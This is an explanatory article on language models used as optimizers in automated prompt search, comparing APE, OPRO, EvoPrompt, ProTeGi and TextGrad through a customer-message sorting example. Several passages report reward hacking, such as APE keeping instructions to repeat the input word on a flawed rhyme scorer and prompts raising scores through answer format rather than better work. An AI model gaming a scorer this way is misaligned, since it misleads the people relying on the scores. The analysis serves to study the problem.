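# Language models as the optimizer in automated prompt search

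## The optimization loop and the question it raises

Automated prompt search uses software to write, test and revise prompts, the instructions placed before each task to tell a language model what to do and how to answer. People first wrote prompts by hand, through trial and error, and small differences in wording turned out to matter. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß et al., 2025) compares two prompts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, on the model Llama-3.3-70B. Both describe an elementary problem with several steps and ask for the answer between the same markers. One scored 37.6% and the other 53.8%, although the lower-scoring prompt reads, if anything, as the clearer instruction.

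Readers can't tell from the text which prompt will do better, so it is more practical to try many. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the problem as a search with three parts: a space of possible prompts, a way to estimate how well each one performs, and a strategy for using the prompts already tried to find new ones. In recent methods, a language model carries out much of that strategy by writing the new prompts.

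Such a system has three parts. The task model does the work, following the prompt that the search is trying to improve. The scorer turns the task model's answers into a number. It may be an answer key, a second language model acting as judge, or any program that measures something the user cares about, such as how fast generated code runs. The optimizer model writes new candidate prompts. Ordinary code passes text between these parts and decides which prompts to keep. The whole cycle, including this code, is the optimization loop. One model can fill two of these roles. In most of the experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a model rewrites its own instructions.

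### One round, worked through

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to sort customer messages into four queues: billing, delivery, returns and account. Staff have sorted 140 old messages by hand. The shop uses 20 of them for training, 20 for validation and 100 for testing. The search starts from a seed prompt: "Read the customer's message and name the right queue: billing, delivery, returns or account." The scorer is a short program that gives one point when the task model's answer matches the staff's choice and zero otherwise.

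Under the seed prompt the task model sorts 16 of the 20 training messages correctly. These are the four errors:

| Message | Task model's answer | Staff's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "The parcel came today but the lid is cracked. Can I swap it?" | delivery | returns |
| "Shoes arrived on time, two sizes too small." | delivery | returns |
| "I paid for express shipping and it took nine days. I want that fee back." | delivery | billing |
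| "I sent the lamp back three weeks ago and still have no refund." | returns | billing |

The code now assembles a request to the optimizer model from the seed prompt, the four errors with their correct queues, and an instruction to write a better prompt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of text the meta-prompt. Four errors is a realistic number, since Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave their optimizer model four errors at a time in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*.

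Suppose the optimizer model returns two candidates. Candidate A reads: "Sort the message by what the customer wants the shop to do. Damaged or unsuitable goods go to returns. Any dispute about money, including a late refund, goes to billing. Parcels that have not arrived go to delivery, and logins or personal details to account. Answer with one word." Candidate B reads: "You are an expert in customer service. Read the message carefully and choose the most suitable queue: billing, delivery, returns or account."

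The task model then sorts the 20 validation messages under each prompt. The seed prompt gets 15 right, candidate A 18 and candidate B 15, so the code keeps A and drops B. In the next round, the code gives the optimizer model A and A's errors. One error might be a message from a customer who wants to "send the jacket back and get my money", which the task model sorted into billing because of the new rule about money. Editing the best prompt found so far is called parent inheritance. A loop can instead edit the seed prompt every time. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes a similar loop that can run either way. The loop replaces the current best prompt only when a new one scores strictly higher, and it stops after seven proposals or a perfect score, whichever comes first.

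### The objective, and why gradients are out of reach

The shop is after the prompt that does best on the messages it will receive in future. In the notation of Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, slightly adapted, it seeks

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,s(M(p,x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a message, *y* the correct queue, and *D* the whole population of messages from which such pairs come. *M(p, x)* is the task model's answer to *x* under prompt *p*, and *s* is the scorer. Nobody can compute the expectation, since most of those messages do not exist yet. The loop makes do with an average over the *n* examples at hand:

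$$\hat{S}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(M(p,x_i),\,y_i)$$

Candidate A's average on the validation messages is 18/20, or 0.90. Some papers, such as *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), define the objective as this validation average. That accurately describes what the code maximizes, but the user wants to maximize the expectation.

Neural networks learn by a more efficient method that uses gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, so a training program can adjust millions of numbers at once to improve the score. Prompts consist of words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. Researchers with access to a model's internals can get around this by replacing the words with lists of numbers, but *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase et al., 2022) notes that this takes a lot of computation for large models and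 that the resulting numbers may not correspond to readable text. The larger obstacle is that companies sell many of the strongest models through an API, which accepts and returns text but doesn't give users access to the weights or gradients.

Optimizing a prompt's wording with gradients is difficult even when the model's weights are public. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried it on BERT and found that the search was unstable and the prompts were often in unnatural English. The remaining option is to try prompts and score them, which takes many calls to the task model. With the settings Prasad and colleagues used (five candidates per iteration, up to ten iterations, 100 scoring examples), a single search can take about 5,000 calls.

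### Why training, validation and test examples stay apart

The shop's three sets have the usual roles, as assigned in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026). Training examples supply the failures that guide a rewrite, validation examples determine which rewrite is kept, and test examples are used once, to measure the final prompt. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), separating the sets keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the estimate of how good the prompt is. This reason differs a little from the one in ordinary machine learning, where a model might memorize its training data, because here the task model's weights never change.

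The bias arises because any score on a small set is partly luck, and picking the top score picks good luck along with good prompts. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rule of thumb for its size. If *k* candidates are in truth no better than the seed prompt, the best of them will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

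where *n* is the number of validation examples and σ<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation, from one example to the next, of the difference between a candidate's score and the seed's. In one of their runs GEPA, a method that works from written critiques, tried nine candidates on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The formula puts the gain from luck at 3.8 points. That is probably too high, because the approximation only holds for large *k*: Hu and Tang note that with four candidates the square-root term comes to 1.67 where the exact value is 1.03. A direct simulation by Giummarra and colleagues gave a median of 2.6 points. The gain GEPA actually showed was 1.3, and on the test questions the chosen prompt did 0.8 points worse than the seed, a difference too small to be significant. On the maths benchmark MATH-500 the same method showed a validation gain of 6.0 points,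 more than luck produced in 95% of simulations, and there the improvement carried over to the test problems.

Hu and Tang measured the effect over whole runs by scoring each loop's final prompt on 600 examples it had never used. The loop's own score was too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries similar to the shop's problem, the loops' own scores rose by an average of 12.5 points with 16 examples, while accuracy on the unused examples was roughly unchanged, ending 0.6 points below the seed prompt's.

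The shop should therefore be somewhat suspicious of its jump from 15 to 18 correct messages. Suppose the seed prompt gets 76 of the 100 test messages right and candidate A gets 84. That gain of eight points is a better estimate than the 15 points measured on the validation set.

### Blind search

The first automatic methods used blind search, which generates prompt variants without information about how earlier ones scored, then keeps the best. Jiang and colleagues translated prompts into German and back to reword them, and choosing the best prompt for each type of fact raised BERT-base's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 31.1% to 34.1%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GPS*, translated prompts through eleven languages, kept those that scored best on 32 validation examples, and repeated the process, which raised average accuracy over ten tasks from 57.5% to 60.7%. Prasad and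 colleagues deleted, swapped, paraphrased and re-inserted phrases at random. Average gains ranged from 2.4 to 9.4 points depending on the model, but two of the three models still ended within about a point of the score from always giving the most common label. Some of the winning prompts made little sense. Accuracy rose, for example, when the search shortened one instruction for sorting tweets into positive and negative to "In this task, you are given a text from tweets. There." In both *GPS* and Prasad and colleagues' method, each round edits the previous round's winners, so scores affect the search only by determining which prompts survive. Rewording may help newer models less. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rephrase prompts without changing their meaning and found no significant gain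 on any of three benchmarks.

### Where an improvement can come from

Candidate A beat the seed prompt by eight points on messages not used in the search. The optimizer model may have understood the errors and fixed them, but this is one of several possible explanations, and we can't determine from the test score which is correct.

Selection among many candidates might account for the gain. A loop that tries enough variants and keeps the best will tend to improve the prompt even if the variants are random, as the blind methods did. Selection also matters when a capable model writes the variants. In Hu and Tang's runs, once the first rewrite was in place, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. The average rewrite did harm, so a loop that accepted every one would have made the prompt worse. But selection explains little of the gain from the first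 rewrite. On TREC, a question-sorting benchmark, between 75 and 100% of first attempts beat the one-sentence seed prompt.

A different kind of explanation is that the feedback contains information the optimizer model lacks. The shop sends late refunds to billing, a house rule that no outsider could know, so the optimizer model could learn it only from the fourth error. Yang and Shi built a task that depends almost entirely on such information. The task model must sort messages into six queues with names such as "trust_safety", and the seed prompt scores zero because it leaves out the names. They also included a blind condition, in which the optimizer model sees neither scores nor failures, to measure the effect of the feedback directly.

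The optimizer model also has a prior, meaning what it expects about tasks, prompts and scoring before any feedback arrives. "Sort the message by what the customer wants the shop to do" is sensible advice for almost any help desk, and a good writer of instructions might have offered it without reading any errors. Random edits have no prior to draw on, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot add significant new information to an instruction. A language model can add a great deal, and the finished prompt doesn't show which sentences came from the errors and which from the model's training.

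Last, the optimizer model may rely on assumptions about the scorer. The shop's program looks for an exact match, so an answer of "I would say returns" earns nothing, and adding "Answer with one word" to the prompt raises the score without improving the sorting. That is harmless, even useful. An instruction to answer "delivery" whenever in doubt, because most messages in the answer key are about deliveries, is less harmless. A more extreme version is reward hacking, in which a prompt raises the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer without doing the intended task better. Separate test data doesn't protect against this, since the same scorer marks the test. For example, the MATH-500 gain that survived testing raised exact-match accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, but Giummarra and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers that were complete and in a form the scoring program could read, more than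 to better mathematics. It is unclear from the figures whether the optimizer model assumed such a scorer from the start or inferred it from the failures.

The explanations also overlap. The model needs some prior knowledge of shops to infer a rule about refunds from four misplaced messages, and a guess about the scorer draws on both prior knowledge and feedback. Separating the explanations requires experiments that remove or corrupt one ingredient while leaving the others in place.

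The answer affects whether such a loop counts as pursuing a goal. If most of the improvement comes from selection, the pressure toward higher scores comes from a few lines of code that compare numbers. But an optimizer model that infers what raises the score and writes prompts accordingly would itself be steering toward higher scores.

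## Proposing prompts from examples and past scores: APE and OPRO

Blind methods such as back-translation reword an existing prompt, but APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) can start without one. In November 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced APE, which gives a language model a few examples of a task and has it guess the instruction. Ten months later, Yang and colleagues published OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which also gives the optimizer model a scored history, meaning earlier prompts and their scores. APE's code uses scores only to choose among prompts, whereas in OPRO they might also help the optimizer model write them, and Yang and colleagues ran several experiments that bear on whether they do. The models involved are now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

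### Guessing the instruction

APE gives the optimizer model a short story in which someone gave a friend an instruction and the friend applied it to five inputs. The story lists the inputs and the friend's outputs, then ends with the words "The instruction was", which the model continues. For the online shop, the inputs would be five customer messages and the outputs their correct queues. One continuation might be "to say which department should deal with each message". The code generates 50 continuations by default, and they differ because the model samples its words at random. For models that can also fill a gap in the middle of a text, Zhou and colleagues put the gap near the start, where instructions usually appear.

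The task model then tries out the candidates, and the code scores them. The simpler score is accuracy. The alternative is the log-likelihood of the correct answer,

$$\log P(y \mid p, x)$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the task model gives to the correct answer *y* when it reads prompt *p* and input *x*. This can register progress that accuracy misses. Suppose the task model gives "returns" a probability of 0.1 for the message about the cracked lid, and a new prompt raises this to 0.4 while "delivery" stays at 0.5. The answer is still wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-likelihood rises from −2.3 to −0.9. Zhou and colleagues thought this finer measure might help in sorting through poor candidates. Across 24 tasks, however, accuracy was the better guide to performance on test data, and they made it the default.

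Scoring every candidate on every training example would take a lot of compute, so APE filters candidates in stages. It scores all of them on a small random sample of training examples, scores those above a threshold on a new sample, and scores only the few that remain on the full training set. APE can then return the highest-scoring prompt, or it can resample by asking the optimizer model for a variation of each surviving prompt that keeps its meaning.

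Without resampling, APE is a blind search, since no candidate depends on another's score. Its candidates are still better than random edits because they come from a model that has a prior about instructions and sees five examples.

APE's main test used 24 simple tasks, such as forming plurals or naming the larger of two animals, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as both optimizer model and task model. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24. The interquartile mean, an average over the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, APE did better than the standard human prompt on 13, equally well on four and worse on four. The human prompts scored below chance on five of these 21 tasks, so matching them wasn't always difficult.

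### Samples, model size and iteration

Much of APE's advantage came from choosing among many candidate instructions. APE beat an earlier method that used only the model's single best guess on all 24 tasks. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 4 to 128, test accuracy rose with diminishing gains, reaching the human level at 64 candidates.

Zhou and colleagues collected 250 instructions from each of eight OpenAI models. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, wrote a higher proportion of good ones. For forming plurals, every instruction from the largest InstructGPT worked reasonably well. For a harder task, picking out the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter, half of its instructions were off topic. Small models still wrote some good instructions, and selection could find them if the sample was large enough. A larger sample can therefore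 partly substitute for a better optimizer model, but finding a good prompt cost less with the larger models, despite their higher price per word.

Resampling added very little. It raised the average quality of the candidates for about three rounds, but the best prompt usually stayed the same. In a comparison on six tasks, it helped slightly where APE had done worse than the human prompts and made no real difference on the others, so Zhou and colleagues left it out by default. These results are weak evidence about the value of feedback, because the optimizer model never received any. Each resampling request contained one prompt without scores and an instruction to preserve its meaning, which ruled out most new ideas.

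APE also produced an early case of reward hacking. One of the 24 tasks was to write a word that rhymes with the input, and the scorer accepted the input word itself, since every word rhymes with itself. Four of the five instructions that survived filtering told the task model to repeat the word, with nearly perfect accuracy. The optimizer model was given no scores, so it can't have learned about this flaw from them. It only had to write a few such instructions by chance, and the selection step kept them because they scored well.

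### What OPRO's optimizer model sees

At each step, OPRO's code builds a meta-prompt from the 20 best prompts so far, in ascending order of score, and three examples picked at random from the training set. Suppose the shop uses OPRO and has tested three prompts on its 20 training messages. The meta-prompt might read:

> Here are some instructions for sorting customers' messages, each with the percentage of messages it sorted correctly. The best one comes last.
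>
> "Choose billing, delivery, returns or account." Score: 70
>
> "Read the customer's message and name the right queue: billing, delivery, returns or account." Score: 80
>
> "Sort the message by what the customer wants the shop to do. Damaged or unsuitable goods go to returns…" Score: 90
>
> Here are some examples of the task.
>
> "I sent the lamp back three weeks ago and still have no refund." Correct queue: billing
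>
> "How do I change my password?" Correct queue: account
>
> "My parcel should have come on Monday." Correct queue: delivery
>
> Write a new instruction that differs from those above and gets a higher score.

The optimizer model could infer from these scores that explicit rules help, and write more of them. It could learn the shop's policy on late refunds from the message about the lamp, but only when that message is among the three examples. The code draws new examples at each step, so the message has a 15% chance of appearing at any one step and about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in ten steps. The meta-prompt doesn't show which messages the best prompt still gets wrong. Yang and colleagues tried replacing the random examples with ones the task model had failed on, and the results were similar. They concluded that the errors alone didn't give the optimizer model enough information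 about their causes. Methods based on written critiques try to supply that information.

The code sends this meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At zero, it always picks the most likely next word, so eight requests would return nearly the same prompt. The task model then tries out the new prompts, the code adds them and their scores to the history, and the next step begins.

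### Results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard

Yang and colleagues ran OPRO on 3.5% of GSM8K's training problems with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, as the task model. They then measured the best prompts on the full test set:

| Prompt | Writer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (no prompt) | | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | InstructGPT, using APE | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | Researchers | 71.8% |
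| "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking…" | GPT-4, using OPRO | 74.5% |
| "Break this down." | PaLM 2-L, using OPRO | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | PaLM 2-L with instruction training, using OPRO | 80.2% |

APE's prompt had raised InstructGPT's accuracy on the same benchmark to 43.0%, from 40.7% with "Let's think step by step", but with PaLM 2-L it scored 13 points lower than that phrase, so a prompt that suits one task model may not suit another. OPRO's margin also depended on the task model. With text-bison, another Google model, OPRO's best prompt scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step" and 65.6% for APE's prompt. The OPRO prompt written by GPT-4 scored only 62.7%.

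On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, OPRO's prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L. Accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on the training examples than on the test examples, as expected when prompts are selected for their training accuracy.

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came early. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. By the sixth step it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. The remaining steps, well over a hundred, added about four points. In later experiments with newer models, scores also plateaued early.

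### Whether the optimizer model uses the scores

Yang and colleagues tested which parts of the meta-prompt mattered by changing them one at a time on two tasks, GSM8K and a BIG-Bench Hard task that involves judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. They repeated most of these runs three times.

The most direct test removed the scores from the history. The search then found worse prompts, which is good evidence that the optimizer model benefited from seeing them. But the code still used the scores to choose which prompts to list and to order them from worst to best, so a model that merely imitated the end of the list would have copied good prompts with or without visible scores. The test therefore measures what showing the scores adds beyond selection and ranking, and two tasks with three runs each are too few for a precise estimate.

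The effect of list order suggests that such imitation does occur. The search found better prompts, and found them faster, when the list was in ascending order of score than when it was in descending or random order. All three versions contain the same prompts and scores, so an optimizer model that relied only on comparing scores should have done equally well with each. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause is recency bias, the tendency of language models to produce text that resembles the end of their input. If so, a scored history helps partly because it puts good prompts where the model is most likely to copy them.

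Yang and colleagues also compared the loop with a single large batch. For GSM8K, they had the optimizer model write 50 prompts at once, with only the seed prompt and its score as history, and none beat the seed on the training problems. The loop needed at most 48 prompts to reach "Let's do the math!", which scored 15.5 points higher than the seed on the test set. On the sports task, the single batch reached 80.0%, while the loop reached 84.5% by its fourth step.

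This batch of 50 prompts is the closest thing in the paper to a blind baseline, and its budget is nearly equal to the loop's. The large gap on GSM8K shows that iteration can help a great deal, in contrast to APE's resampling. But the scores may not be responsible for the gap, because each step of the loop also used three new examples and a list of better prompts to imitate, while the whole batch came from the same request. A loop that derived new prompts from earlier ones, without showing the optimizer model any scores, might have improved just as quickly.

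Leaving task examples out of the meta-prompt also made the generated prompts worse, though ten examples were not reliably better than three. Scores measure how well a prompt did but contain very little information about the task, so the optimizer model has to infer the task from the examples or from the wording of earlier prompts.

A temperature of 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5 the optimizer model often returned the same prompt for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the history. This confirms that the history influences what the model writes, but the influence could come from the prompts in the list, their scores, or both. With the total number of prompts held constant, eight proposals per step did better overall than one, two, four or sixteen. One proposal per step keeps the history most up to date, so its weaker performance suggests that fresh scores were not the main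 constraint. Yang and colleagues' own explanation is that larger batches make the search more stable.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, measured how much a longer prompt history helps on four BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as optimizer models. The baseline meta-prompt contained the latest prompt and its score. Adding the best-scoring earlier prompts, the option closest to OPRO, raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points depending on the models. Adding the earlier prompts most similar to the current one raised it by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Both gains were small, but selecting prompts by similarity worked better than selecting them by score.

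The clearest evidence that a language model can use scores comes from a test unrelated to prompts. Yang and colleagues generated points around a straight line, hid its slope and intercept, and showed models a list of guesses with the error for each. The hidden values were arbitrary, so prior knowledge was of little help. GPT-4 found both values after an average of 17 to 116 different guesses, depending on the line. It often continued a trend. For example, if the error fell as the intercept went from 7 to 6 to 5, it would propose 4.

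Trends in past scores are much less dependable when the guesses are prompts. With PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, "Let's think step by step." scores 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scores 60.5%. Yang and colleagues combined the two ideas in "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which scored only 49.4%. An optimizer model may therefore have no good way to predict which new wording will do better, even if it interprets every past score correctly.

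### Leaving the scores to the code

Other methods don't ask the optimizer model to interpret scores at all. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, assigned that job to an evolutionary algorithm, a kind of search that repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far. In one version, the code picks two parent prompts at random, giving prompt *i* the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

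where *s<sub>i</sub>* is its score. The optimizer model merges the parents into one prompt and changes some of the wording. Once the code has as many new prompts as old ones, it pools them and keeps the better half. In a second version, the optimizer model finds the parts where two prompts differ, rewrites only those parts and combines them with the current best prompt. It never receives a score in either version.

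With GPT-3.5 on 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the two versions beat "Let's think step by step" by averages of 2.5 and 3.5 points. Guo and colleagues also tried choosing parents without regard to their scores, which lowered the average over two other tasks only from 48.2 to 47.5. The drop was small partly because the score-based formula gives prompts of similar quality similar chances of becoming parents. A prompt that scores 50 is only slightly more likely to be chosen than one that scores 45. The code also still discarded the worse half of the prompts after every round, which seems to have provided most of the pressure toward higher scores.

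When Yang and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on GSM8K from two generic prompts, accuracy fell. They attribute this mainly to EvoPrompt's requests not including task examples, so the optimizer model has only the starting prompts to tell it what the task is. With more specific starting prompts on the sports task, EvoPrompt's second version found improvements, though less steadily than OPRO.

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the requests for changes along with the prompts. It keeps 50 units, each with two task prompts, which the task model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The code compares two units on 100 random training problems and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Some of the nine kinds of alteration rewrite the mutation prompt itself, so mutation prompts that lead to better task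 prompts tend to survive.

Some of these alterations show the optimizer model a list of existing prompts. Fernando and colleagues left the scores out because, in preliminary trials, the model "did not understand" them and copied entries from the list. It also tended to imitate the last entry, so in one kind of alteration they listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model they ran from best to worst. This appeared to make the new prompts more varied. The problems with scores are hard to reconcile with OPRO's results, particularly since both teams worked at Google DeepMind with PaLM 2 models. Fernando and colleagues reported no figures from the preliminary trials, so the difference may be due to how each team presented the scores. Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, against OPRO's 80.2% with the same task model. The methods differ in too many respects to attribute this to hiding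 the scores, but showing them to the optimizer model evidently wasn't necessary for a competitive result.

MIPROv2 almost completely separates writing instructions from searching for the best ones. It is a version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) developed in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* for software that calls a language model several times, with a different prompt for each call. The optimizer model first writes candidate instructions for each call, using information about the program and its data. The code then tests a few combinations of instructions and worked examples, each on a small batch of data. A conventional statistical model, designed to learn from scores, predicts which untested combinations are likely to do well. The code tests some of those, updates the predictions with the results, and repeats. The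 original MIPRO beat the alternatives on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy, with the small model Llama 3 8B.

### A blind baseline with an equal budget

Developers have mostly compared their finished prompts with a human-written prompt or with prompts from a rival method. These comparisons show whether a method is useful, but not what the feedback contributed. A 200-step OPRO run tests up to 1,600 prompts, while "Let's think step by step" is a single prompt, so picking the best of so many would give OPRO a large advantage even without feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, developers would need a control search that tests the same number of prompts on the same examples but proposes them without seeing earlier scores.

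Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, ran such a control for OPRO on nine text classification tasks. They optimized only the separator, the short text between the input and the answer, usually "Answer:". OPRO proposed four separators at each of 40 steps, and the control used 160 random separators. One version of the control drew words or parts of words at random from the model's vocabulary. Another had the model continue a few task examples without asking it for an instruction.

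The results were similar. With Mistral 7B as both optimizer and task model, average test accuracy was 76.8% for OPRO, 75.5% for random words and 76.6% for text that followed task examples, compared with 69.4% for "Answer:". With GPT-3.5, random words did slightly better than OPRO. On a news classification task, OPRO's best separator for Llama 2 7B was "The new text is the following:", which looks more like an introduction to the model's answer than an attempt at an instruction. It reached 92.2% training accuracy, as did a random separator beginning "Home Business New".

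Lu and colleagues also tried random separators on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. The best of up to 160 averaged 47.3%, against 38.3% for a step-by-step prompt. This result is weaker than it looks because they appear to have chosen and scored the best separators on the same problems, and the reported percentages fit a set of just 64. If two separators led to different results on only a tenth of those problems, the formula for the gain from luck would give about 13 points, more than the entire 9-point improvement.

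The results on text sorting don't have this problem, since Lu and colleagues measured accuracy on separate test data. OPRO's scored history added almost nothing in this setting, but most of the optimizer models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and may have been too weak to use it. A separator is also too short to contain anything like the shop's refund rule, so random words could compete here in a way they couldn't if the task required specific instructions.

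## Proposing prompts from written critiques: ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA

A score shows how well a prompt did, but not which messages the task model got wrong or why. In OPRO, the optimizer model has to infer this from a list of earlier prompts and a few random examples. In ProTeGi (May 2023), TextGrad (June 2024) and GEPA (July 2025), the optimizer model examines individual results, explains what went wrong and revises the prompt. Each later method shows the optimizer model more of what happened than the one before.

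One error from the online shop illustrates the differences. A customer wrote, "I sent the lamp back three weeks ago and still have no refund." The task model chose "returns", but the shop's staff had put the message in "billing".

### ProTeGi: from errors to critiques to edits

Pryzant and colleagues at Microsoft developed ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients). Its code runs the current prompt on a batch of training examples and collects the errors. It then sends the optimizer model the prompt and four of the errors, each with the correct answer and the task model's answer, and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. One reason might be, "The prompt does not cover customers who have returned the goods and are waiting for their money." Pryzant and colleagues call these critiques textual gradients.

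The next request gives the optimizer model the prompt, the same errors and one critique, with an instruction to write an improved prompt. The model might add the sentence "Complaints about unpaid refunds go to billing." The code makes this request once for each critique, then has the model paraphrase each new prompt twice. Four errors lead to four critiques, four edited prompts and eight paraphrases. The code picks eight of these 12 candidate prompts at random for testing.

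The code keeps the four best prompts after each round and expands all of them in the next, a strategy called beam search. A prompt that contains a good idea but has a mediocre score can therefore still be refined. Expanding four prompts typically produces 32 candidates per round, and testing all of them on every training example would require many model calls.

Pryzant and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins. The code tests one candidate at a time on a few examples and uses the results to decide which candidate to test next. In the version they used most, it picks the candidate *p* with the highest value of

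$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(p)}}$$

where *Q(p)* is the candidate's average score so far, *N(p)* is the number of examples it has had, *t* counts the tests, and *c* sets how much to favour candidates with few results. Pryzant and colleagues set *c* to 2. Suppose that by the tenth test one candidate has sorted nine of ten messages correctly and another has sorted four of five. Their values are 1.86 and 2.16, so the code tests the second one again, because its lower average is also less certain.

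With a budget of 50 evaluations per prompt, changing only how the code spread its tests raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.85 on one task and from 0.61 to 0.66 on another, compared with testing every candidate equally. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

### ProTeGi's comparison with paraphrasing

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech, false political statements, sarcasm in Arabic tweets, and jailbreaks (attempts to make an AI system break its rules). GPT-3.5 was both the optimizer model and the task model. Machine learning engineers wrote the seed prompts in one quick pass. On average, ProTeGi scored 15.3% higher than the seed prompts and 8.2% higher than a method that edits phrases by reinforcement learning. These figures use the highest score among the prompts left at the end of each search. If Pryzant and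 colleagues picked that score using the test examples, as their description suggests, the improvement over the seed prompts is somewhat overstated.

The ProTeGi paper also reports a search that only paraphrased prompts and produced as many new ones per candidate as ProTeGi did. This is close to an equal-budget control, which most developers leave out. ProTeGi beat this search by 3.9% on average, so paraphrasing and selection accounted for most of the improvement over the seed prompts.

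A further experiment repeated both searches 12 times with only six evaluations per candidate. It gives a better idea of where the critiques helped:

| Task | Accuracy with paraphrases only | Accuracy with ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94% | 95% |
| Sarcasm | 86% | 87% |
| False statements | 62% | 64% |
| Jailbreaks | 76% | 81% |

The largest gain was on jailbreaks, a new task that Pryzant and colleagues had defined themselves. A one-sentence seed prompt couldn't convey everything their labels covered, so the errors probably contained information that the optimizer model lacked. GPT-3.5 would already have learned the concept of hate speech well, so there was little to gain on that task.

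Even the 3.9% may overstate what the critiques contributed, because ProTeGi could also change what a prompt asked for, while the paraphrasing search, like APE's resampling, could only reword it. A fairer control would let the optimizer model rewrite the prompt freely without seeing any errors.

Some published examples suggest that this freedom mattered. In one, the seed prompt asked whether a text was hate speech, and the critique objected that the prompt assumed such language was always explicit. The new prompt asked whether the text targeted people for their religion, gender or other characteristics, which didn't address the objection. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that the model had redefined the concept from its own knowledge. In another example, the critique did influence the edit, but it made the prompt worse. The task model had failed to flag a request for common child grooming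 techniques as a jailbreak. The critique called the prompt too narrowly focused on jailbreaks, and the new prompt asked whether a message was about grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi depends on the selection step to remove candidates like this one.

More rounds of critique and revision helped only a little. With the same total budget, generating all candidates in a single round gave F1 scores of 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87 on three tasks, compared with 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 for the full multi-round search. Performance peaked after about three rounds.

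### TextGrad: passing critiques backwards

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from single prompts to systems that combine several language models and other programs. *Nature* published a version in 2025. TextGrad represents a system as a computation graph, a record of which results depend on which. In the shop example, the answer depends on the prompt and the customer's message, and the evaluation depends on the answer. The software that trains neural networks uses the same kind of graph for backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss, a number that measures error, to find how each part of the network contributed to that error.

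TextGrad also works backwards, but it passes text from one step to the next. Its loss can also be text, such as a language model's written opinion of an answer or the output of a program that tests code. Suppose the evaluation of the lamp message is, "The answer was returns, but the correct queue is billing." The optimizer model first writes a critique of the answer: "The customer has already sent the lamp back and wants the money, so this is a payment problem." It then uses the prompt, the answer and this critique to write a critique of the prompt: "Explain that returns handles goods and billing handles refunds." In a final request, it rewrites the prompt to address this second critique.

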